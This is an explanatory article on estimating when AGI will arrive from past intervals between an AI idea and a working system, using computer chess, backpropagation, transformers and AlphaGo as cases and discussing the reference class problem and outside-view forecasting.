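# Estimating how long AGI will take from past intervals between an AI idea and a working system

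## What the estimate claims and how its two dates are set

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do, though sources differ on the exact requirements. A report on AGI timing from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, requires programs that can match any human at virtually any cognitive task, at no more than the human would cost. Nobody has a theory that predicts when such a system will appear, so some forecasters look at how long earlier AI ideas took to become working systems. The simplest version of the argument is that if an earlier idea took N years to become a working system, AGI will take about N years from its own key idea.

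This kind of reasoning, which forecasters call the outside view, starts from how similar cases turned out and leaves the details of the present case (the inside view) for later. A key idea is a method without which nobody could have built the later system in the form it took. A working system is one that meets a stated performance bar. The idea-to-system interval is the number of years from the publication of a key idea to the first working system built on it.

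Three intervals come up more often than any others:

- 1943 to 2016, from the first mathematical model of a neural network to AlphaGo, the program with which the company DeepMind beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players: 73 years.
- 1970 to 2012, from backpropagation to AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its competitors: 42 years.
- 2017 to 2022, from the transformer, a design for neural networks, to OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT: 5 years.

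The longest interval, 73 years, is about fifteen times the shortest, 5 years. If the transformer was the last idea AGI needed, the count starts in 2017. Adding 73 years gives 2090, adding 42 gives 2059, and adding 5 gives 2022, when ChatGPT came out and fell well short of Open Philanthropy's bar. If the missing idea instead appears in 2030, the same intervals give 2103, 2072 and 2035. With a spread this wide, a forecaster can get almost any answer by choosing the right precedent. People who doubt that AGI is near tend to favor the two long intervals, while those who expect it soon tend to favor the short one.

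### Neural networks, training and language models

All three cases concern neural networks, which are programs (in the early days sometimes machines) made of many simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, dates their invention to 1943. A famous early one was the Mark I Perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s. According to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, it connected a 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through a layer of 512 weights.

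Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are right. Suppose a unit receives two inputs, both equal to 1, through weights of 0.3 and 0.5, so its output is 0.8. If the correct answer is 1, the training procedure raises both weights slightly, perhaps to 0.35 and 0.55, which brings the output to 0.9. It then does the same with the next example, and so on for thousands or billions of examples.

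With one layer of weights, it is easy to see which way to adjust each weight, but a single layer can recognise only a limited range of patterns. When there are more layers, a weight near the input affects the output along many different paths. Backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. The mathematics dates from 1970, but the method became famous among neural-network researchers through a 1986 article in *Nature*. A forecaster who counts from 1986 gets 26 years to AlexNet instead of the usual 42. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers. As Brooks points out, "deep" refers to the number of layers, not to depth of understanding.

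A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that developers train on an enormous amount of writing to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. Nearly all current LLMs are transformers.

### Three waits that run together

"How long until AGI?" can refer to three different periods. The first is the wait for any necessary idea that is still missing. The second is development time, the years people need to implement, debug, scale and train a system once every key idea is known. The third is the time the finished product takes to spread through the economy.

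Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post of May 2026, keeps the first two apart. It addresses people who think LLMs will never become AGI and that the field needs a new paradigm (a new family of methods with its own basic design). For the wait it offers nine years, because nine years had passed since the transformer, and it treats that figure as if anything too long. Development is a separate matter in the post: five years went by between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly on scaling up. Put the two figures end to end and a reader in 2026 gets a new paradigm in 2035 and its ChatGPT in 2040. Leave out the wait and the answer is 2031. (The post itself expects the second stretch to be shorter next time, since the laboratories have already scaled up.)

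The spread of a product can take longer than either. According to Communications of the ACM, IBM had a speech-recognition system by 1984 that could reliably transcribe words from a vocabulary of five thousand. Usable dictation reached home computers by the end of the 1990s, and phones in 2011 with Apple's Siri, 27 years after IBM's system. The 1984 system was arguably unfinished, since a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. If "working" means only accurate, development ended in 1984 and the rest was spread, but if it also means quick enough to use, development went on into the 1990s. Open Philanthropy's condition on cost has the same effect for AGI, because a program that matches a human expert at a hundred times the expert's salary would not count yet.

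A little algebra helps to keep the waits apart. Let *a* be the year in which somebody publishes the first key idea, *b* the year of the last one, and *c* the year of the working system. Then

*c* − *a* = (*b* − *a*) + (*c* − *b*).

The left-hand side is the idea-to-system interval, counted from the oldest idea. Only the last term, *c* − *b*, is development time. The two are equal when a system needed only one idea, which is rare in AI. The network model of 1943 came with no procedure for training it, so much of the 73 years to AlphaGo was spent waiting for other ideas. Someone who adds 73 years despite believing that the last idea for AGI has already been published is including waits that they believe are over. People make the opposite mistake just as often, when they believe an idea is still missing but quote the transformer's five years as if development time had already begun.

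### Where a count can start and stop

A single idea has several defensible starting years. The earliest is the year of a precursor, a piece of work that contains part of the idea and often had another purpose. Later, someone publishes a full statement of the method, and someone, perhaps a different person, writes the first implementation, a version that runs. At some point the field adopts the method, so that more than a handful of people are working on it. These events can be decades apart.

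Open Philanthropy's report instead counts from the start of the field. According to the report, people generally date AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. Counting from 1956 measures how long people have been trying to build AGI, which is seventy years as of 2026, regardless of how old the ideas they used were.

The end date is no more definite than the start date. An interval can end when a system first does the task at all, when it outperforms every rival method in its field, when it reaches human level, or when it is widely used. Using human level also requires specifying which humans. In a short 2016 study of AI timelines, Luke Muehlhauser recommends forecasting what machines can do and leaving open how they do it, partly because the incentives to reach a capability are stronger than the incentives to reach it by a particular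 route. For AGI this settles most of the question, since AGI is already defined by a capability, human-level performance. A past interval that ends at a lower bar, such as a first demonstration, is therefore likely to be too short as a guide.

### Computer chess, dated several ways

Chess is a good case to practise on because there is little argument about the final date. On 11 May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, which is the subject of Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine*.

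Deep Blue chose its moves by minimax search. A program using this method considers each move it could make, each reply the opponent could make, and so on to some depth, then scores the position at the end of each line. It works backwards from these scores to choose a move, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the program. An IBM researcher said on PBS that Deep Blue looked through 100 million possibilities a second.

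The fullest list of candidates for the idea behind computer chess comes from van den Herik (2018), in *Computer chess*. John von Neumann published a precursor, the basis of minimax, in a 1928 paper on the theory of games. The usual starting point is 1950, 47 years before Deep Blue's win, when the American mathematician Claude Shannon published a full statement of the idea in "Programming a Computer for Playing Chess". The paper set out a brute-force search strategy, a weighted formula for scoring positions, and a way of deciding when a position is calm enough to score. The Hungarian Tihamér Nemes had published similar ideas in 1949, but they took a long time to reach the West because of the Cold War. Jack Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, later said that the procedure had seemed obvious to his circle well before Shannon's paper and that he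 had thought it not worth publishing.

Implementation came quickly. In 1951 a program at the University of Manchester solved a mate-in-two problem, and in 1958 a group at IBM had a program that could play a whole game on a full-sized board. According to van den Herik, chess research at American universities became intensive and competitive after the Dartmouth workshop, so adoption by the field falls in the late 1950s.

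Edge's short 2016 essay *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives a much later starting point. It puts the age of Deep Blue's core search algorithm, NegaScout, at fourteen years, which dates the algorithm to 1983.

The stopping years also vary. In 1967 the program Mac Hack Six beat Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, in 37 moves, although it had scored only half a point from five games in its first tournament that February. According to BBVA OpenMind's *The rise of Machine Intelligence* (2016), programs had played good chess since the 1970s and later became able to beat the vast majority of people. According to HackerNoon, a technology blog, computers defeated two respected grandmasters in 1989. The stopping year can therefore shift by about thirty years, depending on whether "human level" means the level of a weak amateur or that of the champion.

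Years from each start (rows) to each stop (columns):

| | Plays a full game, 1958 | Beats an amateur, 1967 | Beats grandmasters, 1989 | Beats the champion, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax, 1928 | 30 | 39 | 61 | 69 |
| Shannon's article, 1950 | 8 | 17 | 39 | 47 |
| Alpha–beta in print, 1958 | 0 | 9 | 31 | 39 |
| NegaScout, 1983 | – | – | 6 | 14 |

Alpha–beta, in the third row, is the addition to minimax that made deep search practical. If the program has found that move A guarantees it a score of +1, and the first reply it examines to move B brings the score down to −3, it can reject B without examining the other replies, because the opponent can always choose the first one.

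If a typical chess position has 35 legal moves, plain minimax has to score 35¹² positions, about 3.4 billion billion, to look twelve moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. At 100 million positions a second, that takes more than a thousand years. In the best case, when it happens to examine the strongest moves first, alpha–beta has to score about 2 × 35⁶ positions, or 3.7 billion, which takes 37 seconds at the same speed.

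Alpha–beta easily meets the definition of a key idea, because nobody could have built Deep Blue without it or something like it. NegaScout is more doubtful. It refines alpha–beta, returning the same result after usually examining fewer positions, and without it Deep Blue would probably have been only somewhat slower. The words "in the form it took" give some support to the fourteen-year figure, but that figure mostly measures the age of the newest part. The figures of 39 and 47 years are better. Most of that time was development in the sense used here, much of it spent waiting for faster hardware. On a computer a hundred thousand times slower, the 37-second search would take about six weeks.

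Even the date of alpha–beta depends on whether we count from invention or publication. Van den Herik reports that three groups claim the discovery. Arthur Samuel, known for his checkers program, had developed the technique by the late 1940s but wrote about it only in 1967. John McCarthy thought of it during a talk at the Dartmouth workshop, which he organised, and considered it too obvious to write down. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon published first, in 1958, with what later turned out to be a simpler version. Anyone can check a publication date, but counting from it makes intervals a few years too short when the inventors did not publish promptly, as with Samuel and McCarthy.

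### Fixing the dates first

None of the numbers in the table is wrong, but it would be a mistake to pick a row because it suits a forecast, such as 14 for early AGI or 69 for late AGI, and then find reasons for choosing that row. There is no natural limit to how long an interval chosen this way can be, since every successful system has predecessors as far back as anyone cares to look. Van den Herik's own history opens in 1769, when Wolfgang von Kempelen promised the Empress Maria Theresa a marvellous machine, which turned out to be a chess automaton with a man inside. Counting from that promise to Deep Blue gives an interval of 228 years.

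The remedy is to define the start and end points before counting the years. For chess, the interval might run from the first publication of the last key idea to a program's first match victory over a reigning world champion. That interval is 39 years if alpha–beta was the last key idea, and anyone who disagrees can see which assumption to dispute.

Computer chess is a clean case partly because people in the field fixed their end point in advance. According to HackerNoon, the Fredkin prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion, and it had gone unclaimed for 17 years when the Deep Blue team won it. Simon had used the same end point in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. If he had predicted only that computers would play "good chess", he could have argued that they did so in the 1970s, only slightly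 late.

The same rule then has to apply to every case in the comparison, but the three standard intervals don't follow one rule. AlphaGo's 73 years run from a 1943 model that nobody yet knew how to train to a victory over one of the best players alive. The interval that begins in 1970 runs from a piece of mathematics to a program overtaking rival programs. ChatGPT's 5 years run from a full statement of the transformer design to what Astral Codex Ten calls the transformer's first commercial success. In chess, changing only the starting point moved the answer from 14 years to 69, a factor of about five. Some of the fifteenfold difference between AlphaGo and ChatGPT must also come from the choice of starting point, and nobody can say how much without dating all three cases by one rule.

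## Choosing comparable cases for an event that has no precedent

Even if all three standard intervals followed one rule, a forecaster would still have to show that they resemble the wait for AGI. The past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one are called its reference class. The most natural class for AGI would be earlier arrivals of AGI, but there are none. Forecasters instead use classes such as other AI programs, inventions in general or upheavals in the world economy, and their estimates vary widely with the class they choose.

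### The reference class problem

The problem of choosing comparable cases is much older than AI. Suppose a passenger wants to know the chance that her flight will crash. (The figures are invented.) Aircraft of this make have flown 20 million times and crashed four times, or once in 5 million flights. Her airline, which uses several makes, has flown 30 million times and crashed twelve times, or once in 2.5 million. It has flown this particular make only 50,000 times and never crashed one. Her estimated risk is therefore one in 5 million, one in 2.5 million or zero, depending on which class of flights she uses, and she can't determine from the accident records which class is right.

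In the nineteenth century, the English logician John Venn pointed out that any event has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of the next century, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. His rule excludes the 50,000 flights, which are too few to reveal a risk of one in millions, but it doesn't help the passenger choose between the make and the airline, because neither class contains the other. Narrowing fails sooner for AGI, because a forecaster who goes from inventions to computer programs, then to AI systems, then to attempts at AGI, ends up with a class that has no finished cases.

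Frequentists define a probability as a frequency within a class, so they have to choose the class. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the other main interpretations of probability have the same trouble. On the classical interpretation, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes that are favourable, so somebody has to decide how to divide up the possibilities. The logical interpretation measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, so the answer depends on which evidence is included. A propensity is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and the passenger's flight fits many descriptions of a set-up. Subjectivists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. They can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent beliefs, but then the theory gives no advice about what to believe. If they require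 beliefs to match known frequencies, they again have to say which ones.

Hájek's own solution is partial. He treats every probability as conditional, so a flight can have one chance of crashing given the make of the plane and another given the airline, without contradiction. The passenger still has to decide which one to use. Similarly, someone can accept that there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 if AGI behaves like other software, and still have no idea what chance to give AGI.

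According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), people who make predictions about many individuals at once can limit the problem of choosing a reference class with purely statistical tools. An insurer, for instance, can group its customers in several ways and keep the grouping that best predicted last year's claims. The same tools can't settle an individual case like AGI, which has no earlier outcomes to test the groupings against.

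### The outside view on ordinary projects

People still get good results from reference classes in everyday planning. The classic argument for using them comes from Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which describes a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. This tendency makes forecasts too optimistic.

*Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reprints their best-known example, which happened to Kahneman himself. In 1976 he was on a team writing a curriculum on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked the members to write down how long they still needed to complete a draft, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. The expert said that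 about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought that their own team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

The expert's answer gives both a failure rate and a range of durations, which can be used to estimate the team's chance of finishing by a given date. Of 100 such teams, forty would never finish. If the other sixty finished at an even rate between seven and ten years, twenty would finish within eight years. The team's chance of finishing within eight years was therefore about 20 per cent, and its chance of finishing within 30 months, the longest guess in the room, was close to zero. The reference class was good because all the teams had attempted the same kind of task, and the expert counted from the same stage and included the failures. Its weakness was that it came entirely from one man's memory.

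The formal version of this procedure is reference class forecasting. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) describes it in three steps: identify a relevant class of past projects, build a probability distribution from credible data on enough of them, and compare the new project with that distribution.

Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford's Saïd Business School has done most to apply this method to large projects. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) extends what The Economist called the iron law of infrastructure, the near-certainty of large cost overruns and delays, to megaprojects, which cost billions of dollars. Managers often object that their project is unlike any other. The forecasters of one rail scheme, the A-Train, did so when a reviewer compared their figures with those of earlier schemes. According to *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013), every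 railway has its own site and physical features, but railways are still similar enough for statistical prediction, since most have large overruns and fewer passengers than planned.

In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) tested whether IT projects run further over budget when their managers believe they are unique. They approached 365 organisations, 34 of which supplied records, and obtained interviews on 219 completed projects. Managers rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point on the scale was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 8.7). A project rated 10 would therefore run about 45 percentage points further over budget, on average, than a project rated 1.

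The managers were also usually wrong to think their projects were unique. In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues searched a database of 6,219 other projects for precedents to the 59 that managers had rated seven or higher for uniqueness. They found a precedent for every one, in the same organisation or the same industry. One manager at a logistics company gave a ten to the installation of a standard warehouse package on the grounds that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before, although the company had already installed it at nearly 1,000 other sites.

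Among the 108 projects with schedule data, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no link between perceived uniqueness and delay (Kendall's tau, a measure of association that is 0 when there is none and 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.05). The study's evidence that perceived uniqueness matters is therefore about cost, which makes it less useful for forecasting a date. Even the cost result could have another explanation, since managers may call a project unique when it really is harder. The researchers tested complexity, political sensitivity, unknowns and shifting requirements, and none had a significant effect on its own, but the sample is too small to rule them out. Their general advice, to assume that somebody somewhere has done something similar, also rests on projects that had precedents, whereas no laboratory has yet succeeded in building AGI.

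In 2004 a Swedish official asked Flyvbjerg to help estimate the cost of decommissioning the country's nuclear power plants. Flyvbjerg wrongly thought he couldn't, because no country had carried out such a programme. The official suggested using his data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways as a lower bound. Nuclear decommissioning would presumably carry greater cost risks, so the government could start collecting money on that basis and correct the figure as it learned more. Past cases can therefore still set a limit if they differ from the new case in a known direction. The time between an AI idea and a system that won at a board game would likewise be a lower bound for AGI if AGI is harder and nothing else has changed, but a great deal else has changed.

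A reference class with many cases can still give a wide range of estimates. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) lists the percentages that planners should add to a budget to correct for optimism. These run from 4 to 51 per cent for stations and terminal buildings, and from 10 to 200 per cent for IT systems. If the range is this wide after so many IT projects, we shouldn't expect a narrow estimate from three AI intervals.

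### The dispute over using it for AGI

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, have disagreed about such comparisons since they debated the future of AI in 2008. Hanson puts AI in a class with only two earlier events, the beginnings of farming and of industry, each of which moved the world economy to a much faster rate of growth. Yudkowsky objects to treating a handful of historical parallels as if they were statistics. He says that forecasters who extrapolate well take a series that has followed a straight line for 20 years, extend it by five more with the same margins of error, and then adjust. In his view, they don't pick five events that turned out alike and argue that a sixth must too.

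Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gives the fullest criticism of the term "outside view" in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021). He thinks the outside view would work far better for AGI if there had already been many AGI takeoffs, so he rejects one person's claim that the lack of any past takeoff makes the outside view necessary. He has heard people use the term for reference class forecasting, but also for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods by feel and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only a fifth of the people who use the term have a reference class in mind, and that the others benefit from the good reputation that reference classes earned in studies of forecasting. He recommends dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

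Some readers thought this went too far. One reviewer pointed out that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and nobody proposes giving those up. Another kept both terms, using "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms, without assuming either is better. But this reader agreed that calling Hanson's comparison an outside view made it sound stronger than it was.

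Kokotajlo's most useful distinction is between reference classes, which need many cases that closely resemble the event being forecast, and analogies, which need only a few loosely similar ones. By that standard, Kahneman's curriculum teams come close to a reference class, while the intervals of 73, 42 and 5 years are analogies. These intervals can still inform a forecast, but a forecaster can't derive a probability directly from them as an insurer can from a table of claims.

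With so few cases, each side can pick the ones that suit it. A sceptic about AGI cites self-driving cars, which arrived years after their makers promised them. An optimist answers with Go, where AlphaGo won earlier than many experts expected. Neither can rule out the other's example, so they can keep trading examples for as long as they can think of more. People in these debates call this "reference class tennis".

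In conversations about AI timelines, Muehlhauser sometimes seemed to change another forecaster's mind about one piece of the argument, such as how much weight past failed predictions deserve, but the forecaster's overall estimate rarely moved. He suspected that the arguments they had discussed had not produced the estimate, and allowed that this might be true of his own forecasts. These were only a few conversations, but they are what one would expect if people settle on a date first and then choose a reference class that fits it. A simple check is to ask a forecaster whether they would keep the same class if it had given a date thirty years later.

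### Steady improvement and sudden breakthroughs

Two classes that have little to do with the history of AI show how far apart the answers can be.

Tobias Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) groups AGI with technologies that attract heavy investment and improve gradually in some attribute, such as the top speed of cars, computing power and memory. Progress of this kind rarely jumps, and Baumann thinks a jump is even less likely if intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, because progress then has to come on many fronts. He puts the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than 1 to 2 per cent. He also rejects the argument that ignorance alone justifies a figure like 10 per cent, since the same reasoning would apply to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe or a collapse of the financial system. Someone who gave 10 per cent to each of thirty independent upheavals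 would have to be 96 per cent sure of seeing at least one within the decade.

The weak point is the step from "gradual" to "slow". Suppose AGI requires 100 points on some scale of ability and present systems have 60. With steady progress of two points a year, AGI is 20 years away, but at ten points a year it is four. A forecaster can use the reference class to predict steady progress, but needs other evidence to estimate its speed. One reader replied to Baumann that important measures in AI had been growing tenfold a year since 2012, citing an analysis of the compute (the amount of calculation) that goes into AI systems. Another remarked that steady progress on a chart can conceal a jump in usefulness, because a system that almost works is worth much less than one that works. This reader put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 20 per cent or more, using a definition limited to precisely specified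 tasks. Baumann's decade ends in late 2028, so his forecast is still open. He supported it by observing that nothing comparable to AlphaGo had appeared in the two years since its victory, but that observation predates ChatGPT and no longer supports the forecast.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that LLMs will become AGI and expects it to come from a new, more brain-like paradigm. Once that paradigm produces anything impressive, he thinks it may take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach systems that far outdo people in nearly every field. One objection is that someone would have found such a powerful method by now if it existed. Byrnes concedes that it is rather rare for a very profitable technology to have a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions: the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, wheels on suitcases,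 Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

Critics of Byrnes reply that a weaker version of any new paradigm will come first, and that developers will combine it with LLMs, which would make the jump more gradual. Chess and Go programs took years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Evolution also built the brain through many steps that were each useful, so the brain's method is unlikely to be all or nothing. The steam engine is a good counterexample to the argument from evolution. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that worked, yet someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

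If AGI belongs to the class of sudden breakthroughs, unimpressive results today give little reason to expect a long wait, because there would be few signs beforehand. If the chance of the breakthrough is 2 per cent each year, for example, the chance within ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The 2 per cent is only illustrative. The list of exceptions can't supply a real figure, because it contains the surprises that people remember without a count of the technologies that had none.

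If most of the remaining difficulty in building AGI lies in one missing idea, wheels on suitcases are a better comparison than the speed of cars. Deciding whether it does requires an inside-view judgment, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Five questions for any candidate

Since no reference class is clearly right, the practical approach is to identify how each past case differs from AGI in ways that would make an estimate too short or too long. Five questions cover most of these differences.

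The interval between an idea and a working system measures development time only if the idea was complete at the start. Otherwise it is too long, as with the 69 years from minimax to Deep Blue. A forecaster who thinks that AGI still lacks an idea should add the wait for that idea separately.

A past interval may include years spent waiting for hardware or data, and whether to count those years depends on whether AGI faces a similar wait. Suppose a method took 40 years to succeed and spent 30 of them waiting for faster computers. If today's computers are sufficient for AGI, the comparable interval is ten years. If AGI needs far more compute than anyone can now build, some of the 30 years should count too, and the wait for hardware could even be longer than 30 years. The same applies to data, since a method that learns from examples has to wait until someone has collected them.

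If fewer people worked on a past problem than work on AI today, that is a reason to shorten the estimate, but by much less than the ratio of the headcounts. No correction is needed if the earlier field was as large as today's. Fifty researchers who take 30 years put in 1,500 person-years. Five thousand researchers could put in as much work in under four months, but nobody would expect them to finish that soon, since some steps have to follow others and newcomers often repeat what colleagues are doing. If speed grows only with the square root of the number of people, a hundred times as many work ten times as fast, and the 30 years become three. Baumann doubted even a gain like this, arguing that if highly talented researchers are what is scarce, money can't buy more of them.

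Most past intervals end when a program does one task well, so they leave out the time needed to get from there to AGI, which would do nearly all tasks well. A forecaster should therefore lengthen such an interval or, like the Swedish official, treat it as a minimum. It is a minimum only after correcting for hardware and staff, because slower computers and smaller teams can make an old interval longer than the same work would take now.

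Choosing cases because they succeeded makes the typical interval look too short. Neural networks are famous because they eventually worked, while ideas from the same years that have led nowhere rarely appear in anyone's list. The median of 5, 42 and 73 years is 42. Add two ideas that have gone 60 and 80 years so far without a working system, and the median of all five is at least 60, even though nobody knows how long those two will take. Kahneman's expert avoided this error by mentioning the 40 per cent who gave up as well as those who finished. If somebody chose the cases by a rule that ignored how they turned out, the estimate needs no correction for this error.

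When a forecaster uses older AI cases, correcting for differences in ideas, hardware and staff usually shortens the estimate, while correcting for end points and selection usually lengthens it. There is no reason to expect these corrections to cancel out. Applying only one group therefore biases the estimate, just as picking a favourite precedent would.

It is also better to keep several imperfect classes and average their forecasts than to search for the best class. Suppose three classes put the chance of AGI within ten years at 2, 18 and 40 per cent, which gives a pooled forecast of 20 per cent. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If AGI arrives within ten years, the three forecasts score 0.960, 0.672 and 0.360, an average of 0.664, and the pooled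 forecast scores 0.640. If it doesn't, the three average 0.064 and the pooled forecast scores 0.040. The pooled score is 0.024 lower than the average in both cases. This difference equals the variance of the three forecasts, so it grows as the classes disagree more.

The pooled forecast won't beat the best of the three, but nobody knows in advance which one that is. Pooling also helps less if the classes share most of their cases, as three versions of the history of neural networks would. Kokotajlo warns against weighting methods by intuition and then crediting the result to research on forecasting. The answers to the five questions are a better basis for the weights, provided the forecaster sets the weights before calculating the date they give. Tom Davidson's forecast for Open Philanthropy, which Kokotajlo cites as a proper use of the method, draws on four reference classes.

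## From the first neural-network model to AlphaGo, 1943 to 2016

The longest of the three standard intervals is the 73 years between a 1943 theory of nerve cells and AlphaGo, the 2016 program that played the board game Go. Warren McCulloch, a neuropsychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a mathematician, published the theory. According to Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, historians and scientists often call their paper a landmark, so it is a reasonable place to start counting. For a forecast, though, the important question is how much of AlphaGo people still had to invent after 1943.

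### What the 1943 model could do

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modeled a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or doesn't. A cell fires if the number of excitatory inputs that fired one time step earlier reaches its threshold, unless any inhibitory input fired at that step too.

Switches like these can do logic. A cell with two exciting inputs, A and B, and a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs fired. With a threshold of 1, it fires if at least one did. If A excites a cell and B inhibits it, the cell fires only if A fired and B did not. McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such cells can compute any logical combination of their inputs, as long as the answer is "no" when every input is silent.

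McCulloch and Pitts illustrated this with an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, but one that stays there feels cold. In their network, the cell for "hot" fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The cell for "cold" fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps. They wrote down these rules first, then designed a network of a handful of cells to carry them out.

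This only works if someone can state the rule. Nobody can write down the rule for a good move in Go, so a Go network has to learn its connections from examples. The 1943 theory assumed that connections never change. McCulloch and Pitts did suggest that learning might turn a useless connection into a working one if the two cells it joined were active at once, but they gave no way to choose changes that bring the output closer to a correct answer.

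McCulloch and Pitts had no computer to run a network on, because nobody had yet built a general-purpose electronic one. They did point out that a network with a tape to read and write could compute whatever a Turing machine can, which in modern terms means anything a computer can. So there was a proof in 1943 that networks were powerful enough in principle, but it didn't show how to build a useful one.

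### What the pioneers thought was missing

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought that a billion binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would be enough for a computer to pass for a person in typed conversation, and that machines probably didn't need to get any faster. He saw programming as the main problem. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty workers could finish in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". At that rate, working every day, they would produce 1.1 billion digits, so he was in effect imagining that they would fill the whole store by hand.

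Turing wanted a quicker route, so he proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then teaching it. He had already taught a simple machine a few things with rewards and punishments, but he did not count the experiment as a success because his teaching method was too unorthodox.

Five years later, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) also named our inability to write good enough programs as the major obstacle, though they allowed that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. According to Brooks, McCarthy presumably wrote this passage himself. The group asked for ten people and two months, and expected a significant advance on at least one problem. They were more cautious about neural networks, where researchers had partial results but more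 theoretical work was needed.

Brooks compares Turing's 3,000 person-years with at least a million person-years of AI research between 1956 and 2018, over 300 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because the million covers every branch of AI, including robots and machine vision, while Turing was estimating the work for one program. Still, Turing counted only development time, as though somebody already knew what to write.

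### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, and about 150 moves per game, compared with 80. The search that won at chess had not worked in Go, because nobody had found a good way to score an unfinished position. The paper describes how DeepMind worked around this problem with two kinds of neural network and a different kind of search.

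The policy network suggests moves by giving each legal move in a board position a probability. DeepMind trained a 13-layer network on 28.4 million positions from about 160,000 games between strong players on an internet Go server, each time adjusting the weights to make the human's move more probable. On a million other positions, the network then predicted the human's move 57.0 per cent of the time. The best figure from any other group was 44.4 per cent, which Clark and Storkey of the University of Edinburgh reported in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). Small improvements in accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger.

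DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the copy's moves more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The improved copy beat the original in over 80 per cent of games.

This is teaching by reward and punishment, and Turing had noticed that a pupil taught this way can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. By that reckoning, 1.28 million results carry at most 1.28 million bits. A human's choice among 250 moves can carry up to eight bits, so the human positions could have supplied over 200 million bits, which gave DeepMind good reason to begin with human games.

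The value network predicts who will win from a given position. When it was trained on human games, it memorised their results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind solved this by generating a training set of 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the network now judged positions it hadn't seen almost as well as those it had trained on.

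Monte Carlo tree search combines these judgments. It explores continuations one at a time, and at each position it follows the move with the highest sum of its average result in the continuations tried so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the policy network's probability for the move divided by one plus the number of times the move has been tried.

Suppose move A has a probability of 0.6 and an average result of 0.50 after nine tries, while move B has a probability of 0.3 and an average result of 0.45 after one. If the bonus equals the probability divided by one plus the number of tries, A's total is 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 and B's is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the search tries B next. At the end of each path, AlphaGo scored the position with the value network, played the game out quickly with a cruder policy, and averaged the two results. When its time ran out, it played the move it had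 tried most often.

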